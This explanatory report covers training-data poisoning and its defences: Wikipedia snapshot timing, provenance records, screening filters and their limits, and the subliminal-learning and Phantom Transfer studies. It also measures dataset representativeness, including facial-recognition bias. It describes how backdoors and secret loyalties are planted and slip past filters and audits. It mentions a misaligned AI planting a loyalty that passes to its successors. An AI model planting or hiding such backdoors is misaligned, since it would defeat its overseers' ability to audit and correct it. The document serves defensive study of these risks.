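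Hashes don't detect poisoned data that was already in the publisher's own copy. Wikipedia publishes snapshots of its articles twice a month, and developers train on these instead of the live site. Volunteers often remove vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot preserves whatever an article contained when it was copied. Carlini and colleagues found that the copying software worked through the articles in numerical order at a steady pace, so an attacker could usually predict, to within about half an hour, when an article would be copied. A malicious edit made just before then would stay in the snapshot permanently, and the snapshot's hash would still match for everyone who downloaded it.

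The team estimated from 18 months of past edits that 6.5% of malicious edits to the English Wikipedia would reach a snapshot if the attacker timed them well. Souly and colleagues take their 6.5% figure from this estimate. The team assumed one attempt per article and did not account for the limits Wikipedia places on suspicious accounts. For Wikipedia editions in other languages, the figure ranged from about 1% to 25%.

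The remedy is to change the timing. Editors took 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism, so copying the articles in random order over 24 hours would protect about

1 − 2.5/24 ≈ 90%

of them from an edit made at a random time. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and include corrections by trusted editors. That would catch about 90% of the vandalism that editors eventually remove, compared with 50% after five minutes. The team told the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, and its researchers acknowledged the problem. The paper reports no change to the snapshots.

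### Poison that arrives before the signature

A signature shows only who approved a file and that it has not changed since. A record poisoned before signing, such as one of the spammer's 500 false reports, would still pass every later check of the signature.

Dahme calls cryptographic protection of every stage "the only reliable defenses" against his attacks, but his conclusion overlooks a gap. A compromised labelling firm, which he includes among the possible attackers, could change the labels before signing them, and the file would pass all his cryptographic checks. Catching the change would require comparing the labels with the recordings themselves, or using the accuracy check for each vehicle type that Dahme recommends as a second line of defence.

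Provenance also helps developers clean up after a poisoned record gets into the training data. Developers usually lose track of individual records when they convert text into tokens and pack the tokens into large files for training. A developer who learns that one contributor was malicious may then have to discard the whole dataset. *OriginBlame* (Xue, 2026) presents a tool that keeps each record linked to its contributors through these steps. Xue designed it for people who withdraw permission to use their work, but it would also find a malicious contributor's records. In a test on 219,555 Wikipedia pages, deleting by dataset removed up to 101 times as much data as necessary, while deleting by record removed 1.3 times as much.

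The tool relies on someone having already identified the contributors and doesn't infer missing origins. Deleting training records also doesn't remove their effect from a model already trained on them. To do that, the developer has to retrain the model or use "unlearning" methods, which try to reduce the influence of chosen records.

### Data with no recorded history

Much public data lacks the necessary records. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers and lawyers, traced 1,858 datasets used to fine-tune language models (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023). It found that dataset-sharing sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face listed no licence for more than 70% of these datasets. When Hugging Face did list a licence, its category of permitted use differed from that of the original author's licence 66% of the time. The team reduced the share without a licence to 30% by searching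 papers, code repositories and websites by hand.

The audit is relevant to security because licences and origins get lost in the same way. Mahari and colleagues describe developers repeatedly repackaging collections until users treat a mixture of many sources as one dataset. A user who can't find out the licence probably can't find out who edited the records either. A wrong licence isn't an attack, though, and the audit didn't look for poisoned records.

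Later work found similar gaps. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that only 7.1% of 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face had their training datasets listed in the site's standard fields. It also found that 34.7% of 3,338 datasets had no README, the file that normally describes a dataset's contents. *OpenDataArena* (2025) traces which datasets were derived from others, and its developers had to piece the links together from papers, repositories and blog posts.

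A developer who scrapes a web page can record its address, the time of collection and a hash, but often can't establish who wrote the text or whether the page had changed owners. Carlini and colleagues point out that a general crawl of the web has no trusted original to compare against. They suggest accepting an image and caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. This would force an attacker to poison many sites, but it would also exclude genuine material that appears only once.

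*Generation Provenance Before Behavior Attribution* (2026) distinguishes how a model produced each item of generated data from how that item affected the model later trained on it. Researchers can't reliably explain the effect if nobody recorded how the item was produced. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026) adds that generated datasets can unintentionally contain proprietary content from the original model's training data. A useful record would therefore include the generating model's name and exact version, the prompt, and any source text. It should also link to the provenance of that model's own training data, which is the part outside developers are least likely to have.

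Some researchers use language models to fill in missing data origins, but *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) advises caution because the models may invent them. It is safer to mark the origin as unknown and to keep the data out of training where a hidden fault could cause serious harm. The same paper calls a proof that a model was trained on the recorded data "hollow" unless there are also credible claims about the data itself.

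### Tracking everything that enters a frontier model

Some researchers want the developers of the most advanced models to go further and account for every training record. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a self-described rough research note from Forethought, warns that a foreign state, an employee or a misaligned AI system could plant a secret loyalty in a model. If that model did most of a company's AI research, it could pass the loyalty on to its successors. Forethought recommends that companies keep tamper-proof records of all training data, prevent anyone from swapping a deployed model for another, and audit each finished model.

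The argument for tracking data is that an attacker could otherwise insert data that no one else ever sees. Auditors would have only the model to examine, and if the model's hidden loyalty appears only after a password, they would have to find it without knowing the password. With a complete record, the company can filter the data before training and use the saved copy afterwards to decide what to test. Forethought expects audits without such a record to be insufficient eventually, and accepts them only as a temporary measure. In January 2026, it suspected that the leading companies ran audits but could not reliably prevent someone from swapping a model.

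Whether companies should pay for this now depends on how soon the attacks become dangerous. Forethought thinks they become catastrophic only when AI systems match human experts at AI research, and that ordinary testing could probably catch a secret loyalty today. A company might therefore reasonably wait, although Forethought argues that the infrastructure may take a long time to build, so companies may have to start well before they need it.

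Tracking would also fail to stop some attacks. An employee could submit poisoned data through the normal process, where it would be recorded and look harmless. *Phantom Transfer* already demonstrates such data for simple biases, and Forethought lists more dangerous versions as an open research question. Forethought suggests that companies accept data generated partway through a training run only after tracking and vetting its origin.

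Forethought doesn't estimate the cost, but expects that AI will have made the engineering much faster by the time the risk is serious. In smaller-scale tests, Xue measured a slowdown in data processing of 1.3% to 4.0% with Hugging Face's software and 2.1% to 19.0% with another program, Datatrove. Storing the hashes would cost little. A training set of 260 billion tokens, divided into documents of 1,680 tokens, has about 155 million documents, and their hashes would take up about 5 gigabytes. Neither Xue nor Gan and Ghodsi tested a system close to the size of a frontier company's. The larger expense is probably the staff time needed to send every web crawl, contractor's file, user rating and batch of model-written text through one recorded entry point, and to close every other route into training.

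## Screening a dataset for manipulated records

Someone can submit poisoned data through the normal process with complete records and valid signatures, so a developer has to examine the contents to catch it. The methods range from counting words, which takes very little compute, to having a language model rewrite the whole dataset. Each method detects a particular trace that an attack might leave, and misses attacks that don't leave it.

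### What a filter has to achieve

Suppose an attacker has hidden 250 poisoned documents in a collection of 260 million. In the gibberish experiment by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to work, and the largest training set would have held about 260 million documents if they averaged 1,000 tokens each.

If reviewers read 10,000 documents picked at random, the chance that they see even one of the attacker's is

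1 − (1 − 250/260,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.0096, or about 1%

They would have to read about 3.1 million documents to raise the chance to 95%, and would still have to recognise the poisoned ones.

A filter can check every document. Suppose it catches 90% of the poisoned documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of the clean ones:

poisoned documents removed = 0.9 × 250 = 225

clean documents removed = 0.001 × 259,999,750 ≈ 260,000

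Only about one flagged document in 1,160 is the attacker's, so the filter can't identify the attacker's documents. It can't show that an attack took place either, because a clean collection would produce almost as many flags. But removing every flagged document leaves only 25 poisoned ones and discards just 0.1% of the collection. In the experiments, 100 poisoned documents were too few for the attack to work. Those experiments tested a single harmless behaviour, though, so 25 documents may not be safe in every case.

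An attacker who knows about the filter can compensate by planting 2,500 documents so that 250 get through. At the 0.13% success rate that Graf and colleagues estimated for web comments, this would require attempts on about 1.9 million pages, ten times the 190,000 needed without the filter.

The calculation holds only if the filter detects the attack. A catch rate of 90% is an average over attacks that somebody has already tested. One attacker's documents are usually similar, so a filter may catch nearly all of them or nearly none. If it catches none, all 250 stay in the dataset and the developer has discarded 260,000 clean documents without any benefit.

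### Sources, duplicates and word counts

The easiest checks to run don't depend on what a record means. A developer can count the records from each source and look for a sudden increase, or for many new accounts submitting similar records. The developer can also find exact copies by comparing hashes and near-copies by comparing short runs of words. In the spam filter example, 500 "not spam" reports from a few hundred new accounts would stand out. These checks fail when the attacker uses older accounts and words each record differently. The 250 gibberish documents had different text apart from the trigger, so comparing hashes would have found none of them.

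Word-frequency comparison identifies words that are more common in new data than in a reference set the developer trusts. The developer divides each word's frequency in the new data by its frequency in the reference set and examines the words with the highest ratios. In the spam example, the share of legitimate messages containing "refinance" rose from 0.1% to 9.2%, a ratio of 92 that would put the word near the top of the list.

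*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on several known attacks. In one published dataset, every poisoned record contained the invented word "BadMagick", and the filter caught them all and flagged no clean records. In another, about Israeli dishes, it caught none, even with a clean version of the data for comparison.

The method also works poorly on rare triggers in very large collections. A string that occurs 250 times in 260 million documents is no more unusual than many surnames, part numbers and spelling mistakes.

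### Outlier detection

An outlier detector flags the records that differ most from the rest of the dataset. It compares the records' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model produces so that similar texts get similar lists.

*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a test of three text detectors on 5,040 ordinary maths examples and 100 poisoned ones. The cutoff was set to flag the most unusual 2%. Most configurations found no poisoned examples, and the best still missed most of them. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of poisoned examples found, was 0.378 out of 1.

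Screening is difficult because unusual records are often legitimate and poisoned ones can look ordinary. A detector also needs clean examples to learn what normal data looks like. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) notes that an earlier outlier-based defence became much less effective without clean examples.

### Activation clustering

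Chen and colleagues' own method needs no trusted data, but it requires training a model on the suspect dataset. They designed it for classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. In one of their examples, an attacker adds pictures of stop signs bearing a sticker and labels them "speed limit". The trained model gives these pictures the same label as real speed-limit signs, but for a different reason, and the difference shows up in its activations, the numbers its internal units produce for each input.

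After training, the developer runs every record through the model and saves the activations of the last hidden layer. They then sort the records by label, compress each record's activations to ten numbers, and use the standard k-means algorithm to divide each label's records into two groups.

Because k-means always produces two groups, the developer has to decide whether one of them is poisoned. The most reliable test is to train a new model without the suspect group and have it classify that group. If the new model identifies most of the "speed limit" pictures as stop signs, the labels were false. Comparing the groups' sizes is quicker. Clean categories split between 50/50 and 70/30, while categories with 15% poison split 85/15. A score for how well the groups separate also helps, but two of the ten poisoned categories scored no higher than some clean ones.

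In a set of handwritten digits, 10% of them poisoned, the method separated poisoned from clean images with 99.97% accuracy. Applying k-means to the images themselves achieved only 58.6%. Chen and colleagues also tested the method on film reviews, after adding the string "travelerthehorse" to positive reviews and labelling them negative, and it separated the poisoned reviews from the clean ones perfectly. The most prominent words in the smaller group, 479 of 5,277 reviews, included that string, "good" and "fun", so a person could quickly confirm the attack.

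These tests poisoned a large share of the records in a category, between 10% and 33%. The method also depends on clean and poisoned records producing clearly different activations. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), the two groups no longer separate well when the trigger is subtle, such as a single altered pixel.

### Spectral signatures

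Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, also examine a trained model's internal numbers. If a trigger reliably predicts a label, training tends to strengthen the model's response to it. Poisoned records then lie far from the average in one particular direction, and the algorithm finds that direction:

1. Train a model on the whole suspect dataset.
2. Choose one label. For each of its n records x₁ to xₙ, save R(xᵢ), the list of numbers that a late layer of the model produces.
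3. Calculate the average of these lists, R̄ = (1/n) × [R(x₁) + … + R(xₙ)].
4. Subtract R̄ from each list and stack the results as the rows of a matrix M.
5. Find the top right singular vector of M, called v. This is the direction in which the records vary most around their average.
6. Give each record the score τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)², the square of its distance from the average in that direction.
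7. Remove the records with the highest scores. The number to remove is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned records the developer expects.
8. Repeat steps 2 to 7 for every other label, then train a new model from scratch on the remaining data.

Tran and colleagues tested the algorithm on CIFAR-10, a collection with 5,000 training photos for each of ten labels. They added 250 or 500 mislabelled photos with a small mark as the trigger. In the 16 main tests, the trigger made the first model misclassify photos between 74% and 99.9% of the time. After the removal step, the trigger caused errors in the new model about as often as in a model trained on clean data. In nine of the tests, no poisoned photos remained in the dataset. In the worst test, 57 of 250 remained, too few for the backdoor to work.

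The method discards many clean records. If the developer expects up to 250 poisoned photos and doesn't know which label the attacker chose, the algorithm removes 375 from each of the ten labels. That is 3,750 photos, of which at least 3,500 are clean.

Tran and colleagues also proved a condition under which the two groups separate:

‖μ_clean − μ_poisoned‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

Here μ_clean and μ_poisoned are the average vectors of the two groups, σ² is an upper limit on the variance within each group, and ε is the poisoned share. The condition requires the averages to be about 11σ apart when ε is 5%, and about 2,500σ apart when ε is 250 in 260 million. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method can work at smaller distances, but the formula shows why very rare poison is hard to find this way. Web text also has no labels that would divide it into smaller groups with a higher poisoned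 share.

In 2018, Tran and colleagues described spectral signatures as a property of all known backdoor attacks. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes an exception, in which the model represents poisoned images in nearly the same way as clean ones. A defence based on spectral signatures was tested on 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, and was given the category to search. It flagged 135 images, but in most tests none of them was poisoned. The defence is still used, and *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models trained on program code.

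### Review and rewriting by a language model

A language model can classify each record by its meaning, so it can catch attacks that contain no odd words. In tests by Draganov and colleagues, a model with a description of the attack found every poisoned record in the Israeli dishes dataset, where word counting had found none. It also found all 1,035 poisoned examples in each of two datasets that hid coded signals in harmless answers, though it had been given the codebook for those signals.

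The model did worse without a description. It caught every "BadMagick" record but also flagged 6% of the clean ones, and on an entirely clean dataset it flagged 7.8%. At that rate, a developer who removed every flagged document would lose about 20 million out of 260 million.

Language models also have known weaknesses as judges. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) lists sensitivity to the wording of the request, the order of the options and length, and a preference for text that resembles their own. It also shows that a biased judge can pass its bias to another model just by choosing between two answers. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) studies a related effect, in which selecting examples from an existing dataset transfers a preference without any new text. A filter also selects data, so a compromised filtering model might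 poison a clean dataset. Neither paper tested a filter that only discards suspicious records, but the possibility is a reason to protect the filtering model as carefully as the data.

A developer can paraphrase a dataset without first finding the poisoned records. A model rewrites every record, which should break any trigger that depends on an exact string. This takes a lot of compute because the model has to produce the entire dataset again. Attacks that depend on meaning can survive. In the experiment by Graf and colleagues, rewriting preserved about two-thirds of the false claims. The new dataset is also written by a model, which the developer has to be able to trust.

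### Tracing a bad output back to its source

When a trained model misbehaves, a developer can look for the records responsible. The most direct way is to remove one record, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour changes, but testing every record this way would take one training run per record. Influence functions estimate, without retraining, the effect of removing a record.

Tracing starts from a bad output, but a backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains the trigger. Tran and colleagues note that influence functions could help detect attacks that reduce general accuracy but don't directly apply to backdoors, which cause no errors on typical test examples. Chen and colleagues make the same objection to older methods that measure each record's effect on accuracy.

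Tracing is therefore most useful after an incident has exposed the trigger. Even a plain text search may then find other records that contain it, and provenance records can show who contributed them.

### Subliminal learning

All of these methods look for a recognisable difference between poisoned and clean records. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect, which they called subliminal learning, that leaves no difference a reader could see. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment. The researchers instructed a "teacher" model to love a certain animal, such as cats, had it produce sequences of numbers, and discarded any output that contained anything else. A "student" model trained on the numbers sometimes acquired the teacher's preference. The effect was reliable with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also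 appeared in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model. According to the abstract of *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, standard audits of training data would not catch subliminal learning.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues consider it fragile. In their experiments it depended on LoRA, a form of training that takes less computation and adjusts a small add-on instead of all the model's weights. The effect disappeared when they trained every weight, and largely disappeared when they tested the model with different standing instructions from those used in training.

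Feng and colleagues dispute the conclusion about LoRA. With 25,800 examples from a cat-loving teacher, a student with the smallest LoRA add-on named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. With 500,000 examples, the fully fine-tuned student also acquired a strong preference for cats. The same kind of data can therefore have little effect in one training run and a large effect in another, so a small trial run doesn't show that a dataset is safe for the real one. Feng and colleagues recommend that auditors consider how a developer will use the data.

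Subliminal learning works best as an attack when the teacher and student start from the same base model. Draganov and colleagues report that a Qwen model trained on numbers generated by GPT-4o acquired almost none of the preference. A record of which model wrote each item therefore helps a developer judge the risk, even when the items themselves show no sign of manipulation.

### Phantom Transfer

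In a study published in February 2026 and later revised, Draganov and colleagues tested whether a similar effect could work between unrelated models and in realistic data. They used a teacher model that favoured one of four targets (Catholicism, Joseph Stalin, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom) to write short answers to Alpaca, a set of 52,000 ordinary instructions. They then removed recognisable references to the target and trained four main student models on the result: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-2-13B.

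Each student answered 50 versions of a question such as "Name your favourite country", and the effect was measured by how often it named the target. Models trained on clean data almost never did. The attack succeeded in nearly all combinations of teacher, student and target, but failed when GPT-4.1 was the teacher and Stalin was the target. In three additional student models, success ranged from 6% to 96%. In a separate test with 30 public figures, the attack worked for more of them on larger models.

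They then tested ten defences that act on the data, plus a control that removed 10% of the records at random. For each of these eleven, the table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named the target after training on the treated data from the Gemma-3 teacher.

| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal of 10% (control) | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Word frequency, general reference set | 72% | 84% | 59% | 36% |
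| Word frequency, clean version of the same data | 68% | 84% | 57% | 34% |
| Language model, no description of the attack | 74% | 62% | 47% | 34% |
| Language model, full description of the attack | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Paraphrasing every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |
| Activation clustering | 56% | 64% | 49% | 30% |
| Spectral signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
| SPECTRE, a later statistical method | 56% | 82% | 57% | 36% |
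| Isolation forest, an outlier detector | 50% | 68% | 76% | 32% |
| Classifier trained on real poisoned examples | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |

No defence reliably removed the poisoned records. The language model given a full description of the attack, including its target, its method and examples, flagged only 1.4% to 5.8% of the records, all of which were poisoned. The classifier was trained on examples of these exact attacks, which a real defender would not have, yet it stopped only one attack out of four.

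Paraphrasing cut the Reagan result from 78% to 24% but raised the United Kingdom result from 36% to 52%. Draganov and colleagues call the reductions from paraphrasing and from the informed language model "marginal", which understates the effect of paraphrasing on the Reagan result. They had too little computing power to test individual results for significance, so small differences in the table may be noise.

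Some features of the experiment made the poison harder to detect. The datasets were entirely poisoned unless otherwise noted in the paper, while activation clustering and spectral signatures are designed to find a poisoned minority within a clean majority. Draganov and colleagues also gave those two methods embeddings from a general-purpose text model. The original versions use the activations of a model trained on the suspect data, because that training makes the poison stand out. The table is therefore weak evidence of how well the original methods would detect a small amount of this poison.

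The informed language model had a different disadvantage. Draganov and colleagues had already used the same model, GPT-5.1-mini, to remove suspicious records from the poisoned data, so the defence was searching for records it had failed to flag. This difficulty is realistic because an attacker can pay for the same model as the defender, but a different reviewer might do better.

Feng and colleagues report that follow-up investigations found subtle traces of the preference that people and language models can often identify by reading the data. Draganov and colleagues didn't formally test human reviewers. Some traces are easy to understand once someone points them out. In the pro-UK dataset, for example, a list of things people forget for a party included "bin liners", a British term. The original claim that "you cannot filter it out" even with full knowledge of the attack is therefore too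 strong. A developer who notices such a slant can also reject the whole dataset without finding every affected record.

Audits of the trained model sometimes caught the attack. When an auditor asked the models directly about their favourite things, a judge found something wrong in 100% of tests on the ordinary pro-Reagan attack, compared with 30% for an unpoisoned model. Audits were much less effective against a backdoored version, in which a mention of Reagan triggered a preference for Catholicism.

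### When the count matters and when the share does

Phantom Transfer seems to contradict the finding by Souly and colleagues that the number of poisoned documents determines whether an attack succeeds. In tests on Gemma-3, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 had the same effect as 4,000 among 10,000. The poisoned share was 40% in both datasets. If only the number mattered, the second dataset should have had a stronger effect.

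The difference probably comes from the behaviour the attacker wants. Clean answers to ordinary questions may counteract a general preference, as with the planted opinions that faded after instruction training, but they may do less against a backdoor because they rarely contain its trigger. A commenter on *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, an online post about the work, suggested that clean data had this counteracting effect. Nobody has tested the explanation directly, and the experiments also differ in their models and stages of training.

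How open-ended the questions are also matters. In Draganov and colleagues' tests, 5,000 poisoned answers to very open-ended questions made the model name the target more than half the time, while the same number of poisoned answers to moderately open-ended questions made it do so less than 20% of the time. Feng and colleagues found that more examples strengthen subliminal learning even when every example comes from the biased teacher. Half of the 50,000 training examples for the backdoored version of Phantom Transfer were poisoned, so it is unclear which rule applies there.

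A random sample will almost certainly miss a backdoor that needs only 250 documents out of 260 million, though a reviewer who happened to see one of those documents might notice the gibberish. An attack that needs 40% of the data will make up about 40% of a random sample, but each record may look harmless on its own. A reviewer is more likely to notice a slant by comparing the whole sample with data from other sources.

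### Combining methods and reporting a clean result

Filters work best together when they check for different things. If two filters each catch 90% of the poisoned documents and their misses are unrelated, 1% get past both, or two or three out of 250. If both check for unusual words, they will probably miss the same documents, and the second will add little except more false alarms.

A developer can reasonably apply source limits, duplicate removal and word-frequency comparison to all of a large web collection, and have a language model review the sources they trust least. Post-training data is smaller and often easier for a person to read, so a developer can have both a language model and a human examine all of it. They should also compare each supplier's data as a whole with the others'. Activation clustering and spectral signatures suit datasets with labels, such as images or spam reports.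 Paraphrasing makes sense for text from outsiders when the exact wording doesn't matter.

Screening can't replace safeguards during and after training. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes methods that reduce the influence of poisoned data during training and others that check the finished model for poisoning. These safeguards are the main protection against attacks that screening misses.

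A developer can measure how well the filters work by adding known poisoned records to a copy of the dataset and counting how many the filters catch. If the filters find nothing in the original dataset, the developer should report the methods used, their settings, the attacks tested and the catch rate for each attack. The developer can then claim that the filters found no sign of those attacks, but not that the dataset is free of poisoned records.

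If reviewers read 10,000 randomly chosen documents, find no poison, and would have recognised any they saw, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 documents in the whole dataset are poisoned. That rules out an attack that needs 40% of the data. But a collection of 260 million documents could still contain up to 78,000 poisoned ones, more than 300 times the number in the gibberish experiment.

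## Checking that a dataset represents the people and cases it will serve

A dataset can be free of poisoned records and still poorly represent the people who will use the model. Representativeness is how closely a dataset matches the population and conditions in which the system will work. Where the match is poor, the model tends to make more mistakes. These mistakes help attackers. They are also unfair to the people affected, which is partly why some laws require representative data.

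### How attackers use thin data

Suppose the email company's spam filter misses 5% of spam in most languages but 12% of spam in Portuguese, because it was trained on very little Portuguese mail. A spammer who writes in Portuguese gets 2.4 times as many messages through. He can find the gap by opening an account, sending himself spam in several languages and counting which messages arrive. He can then reuse the wording that worked, so a careful attacker can get more than 12% of his messages through.

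Having little data about a group can also make poisoning easier. Training reduces the average loss over all records, and a group with 2% of the records has little influence on that average. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, designed attacks that make a model fail on one group of ordinary inputs. *Fragile Giants* (2024) places these attacks between those that lower overall accuracy and those that target a few chosen inputs. Subpopulation attacks need no trigger, so a defender has no odd word or pattern to look for. Jagielski and colleagues also proved that, under some assumptions, no defence can stop these attacks.

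Some groups are easier to target with poisoning attacks than others. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) reports that the success of the strongest attacks correlates closely with the difference in loss between a clean model and one that gets the group wrong. Measuring the error rate for each group can reveal either such an attack or an unintentional gap in the data, but it doesn't show which caused the errors.

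### Deciding what the data should match

The first step is to write down who will use the system and for what. The email company might write "all mail arriving for our customers next year". It then lists the groups and conditions that could affect the filter, such as language, message length and type of attachment, and finds a reference source for how common each one is, such as a random sample of incoming mail.

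The conditions in which a system is used can affect its accuracy as much as the group a person belongs to. Live facial recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist. *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, reports that one such system recognised 84.2% of volunteers on one day in Oxford Street and 93.3% on another at Piccadilly Circus. The range between ethnic and gender groups was slightly smaller, from 86.5% to 94.3%. The mix of volunteers changed from day to day, so these figures do not fully separate the effects of conditions and group. All five days of filming were bright and sunny, so the system was not tested on winter evenings.

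For a language model, the list should include kinds of task. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, examined eight sets of cybersecurity test questions. In four, more than 95% of the questions tested knowledge, and in a fifth, more than 95% tested analysis. A high score on any of these five is little evidence of the other skill.

### Testing for a difference

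For categories such as language, the chi-squared test compares the number of records in each category with the number expected if the dataset matched the reference:

χ² = sum over all categories of (observed − expected)² ÷ expected

Suppose 10% of the mail customers receive is Portuguese, but only 200 messages in a dataset of 10,000 are. The expected numbers are 1,000 Portuguese messages and 9,000 others, so

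χ² = (200 − 1,000)²/1,000 + (9,800 − 9,000)²/9,000 ≈ 711

With two categories, chance alone produces a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so this dataset clearly doesn't match. The result depends heavily on the number of records. In a dataset of a million, a Portuguese share of 10.1% would give 11.1, which is statistically significant even though the gap makes no practical difference. In a dataset of 50, one Portuguese message instead of the expected five would give only 3.6, which is below the threshold. The company should decide beforehand how large a gap matters, and look at the shares as well as the test result.

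Images and text can differ in ways nobody thought to list. A classifier two-sample test looks for such differences by training a model to tell the two datasets apart. *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023), a review, discusses a 2004 version of the idea by Friedman, and *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) sets out five steps:

1. Take equal numbers of records from the dataset and from real use, and label them 0 and 1.
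2. Shuffle them and divide them into a training part and a test part.
3. Train a classifier on the first part to predict the label.
4. Measure its accuracy on the second part.
5. Calculate how likely chance would be to produce that accuracy.

If the two sources don't differ, the classifier will do no better than chance on average. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) approximates its accuracy in that case with a normal distribution with mean 1/2 and variance 1/(4n), where n is the number of test records. With 2,000 test records, accuracy above about 51.8% would occur by chance less than 5% of the time.

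If the only difference is that Portuguese makes up 2% of the dataset and 10% of real mail, the best classifier assigns every Portuguese message to real mail and everything else to the dataset. It correctly classifies 10% of the real mail and 98% of the dataset, for an average accuracy of 54%. A test on 2,000 messages would usually detect this difference. With 100 messages, the cutoff for detecting a difference rises to about 58%, so the test would usually miss it.

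The classifier may also detect a harmless difference, such as a new date format. A person should read the messages it most confidently assigns to real use, since these show what the dataset lacks.

### Measuring error by group

Suppose the company now tests its filter on 10,000 spam messages, 200 of them Portuguese. The filter misses 12% of the Portuguese messages and 5% of the others:

overall miss rate = 0.02 × 12% + 0.98 × 5% = 5.14%

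The overall rate is only 0.14 percentage points above the rate for everyone else, so it hides the gap. If Portuguese speakers make up 10% of real users and each receives as much spam as anyone else, the true overall rate is

0.10 × 12% + 0.90 × 5% = 5.7%

The Portuguese rate is also uncertain because it comes from only 200 messages. The usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(0.12 × 0.88 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.045

or 4.5 percentage points either way. The true rate probably lies between 7.5% and 16.5%. The company can conclude that Portuguese speakers get worse protection, but not how much worse. With 50 messages, the margin would be 9 points and the test couldn't establish a gap at all. Reducing it to 2 points would take about 1,000 Portuguese messages, so the company should test a small group more heavily than its share of users would suggest.

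These formulas assume that every case is independent. Ten copies of one spam message, or ten photographs of one person, provide less information than ten separate cases.

### Gender Shades and later measurements

The best-known measurement of this kind, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), tested software that labels a face as male or female. It ran products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ on official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Overall accuracy was between 87.9% and 93.7%, but the products misclassified between 20.8% and 34.7% of darker-skinned women, compared with at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

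Existing test sets made such a gap easy to miss. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of the subjects in one that Buolamwini and Gebru examined and 86.2% in another. To check whether poor photographs explained the result, they looked only at the photographs of South African members of parliament, which were more consistent in quality, and found the same pattern. The companies hadn't disclosed their training data, so they couldn't show that a shortage of darker-skinned women in that data caused the errors.

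Large gaps still existed in 2025. British police use facial recognition to search the Police National Database for unknown suspects. A government *Summary* (2025) puts the volume at about 25,000 searches a month, against some 19 million photographs taken in custody. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test of the software with 401 volunteers and about 180,000 custody photographs. When the volunteer was not in the database and the match threshold was 0.8, the software returned a false match in these shares of searches:

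| Group | False-match rate |
|---|---|
| All volunteers | 2.7% |
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

The figure for Black women comes from 60 people, each photographed several times. The laboratory reports a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, which means a margin of about 5 points either way. Treating each photograph as a different person would have made the margin look about half as wide. The gap is large even allowing for the wider margin.

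At the stricter threshold of 0.9, the false matches disappeared, but the software missed more people who were in the database. It found 97.9% of Asian, 91.3% of White and 86.9% of Black volunteers. An operator therefore has to measure both false matches and missed matches at the threshold it will use.

The National Physical Laboratory also found that most people falsely matched to a photograph were from the same demographic group as the person in it. If a company used similar software to open a door for anyone who resembled a face on its staff list, an intruder from a group with a high false-match rate would be more likely to get in, provided some staff belonged to that group. The laboratory didn't test such a door, and a shorter list would produce fewer false matches for everyone.

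The Home Office, the ministry that provides the database, has bought replacement software. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that the software made every correct match and no false ones for any group within a range of thresholds. This is a large improvement, but finding no errors in a test doesn't prove that the true error rate is zero. If none of 60 people experiences an error, the true rate could still be nearly 5%.

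A gap may go unfixed even after it has been measured. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that the database was running version 5.5 of the software when 5.9 was current, and the supplier says upgrades have greatly reduced the bias. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, reports that forces successfully lobbied to keep the biased system because a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. The ICO, the data protection regulator, learned of the bias only about a week before it responded publicly, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

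### When a test finds too few errors

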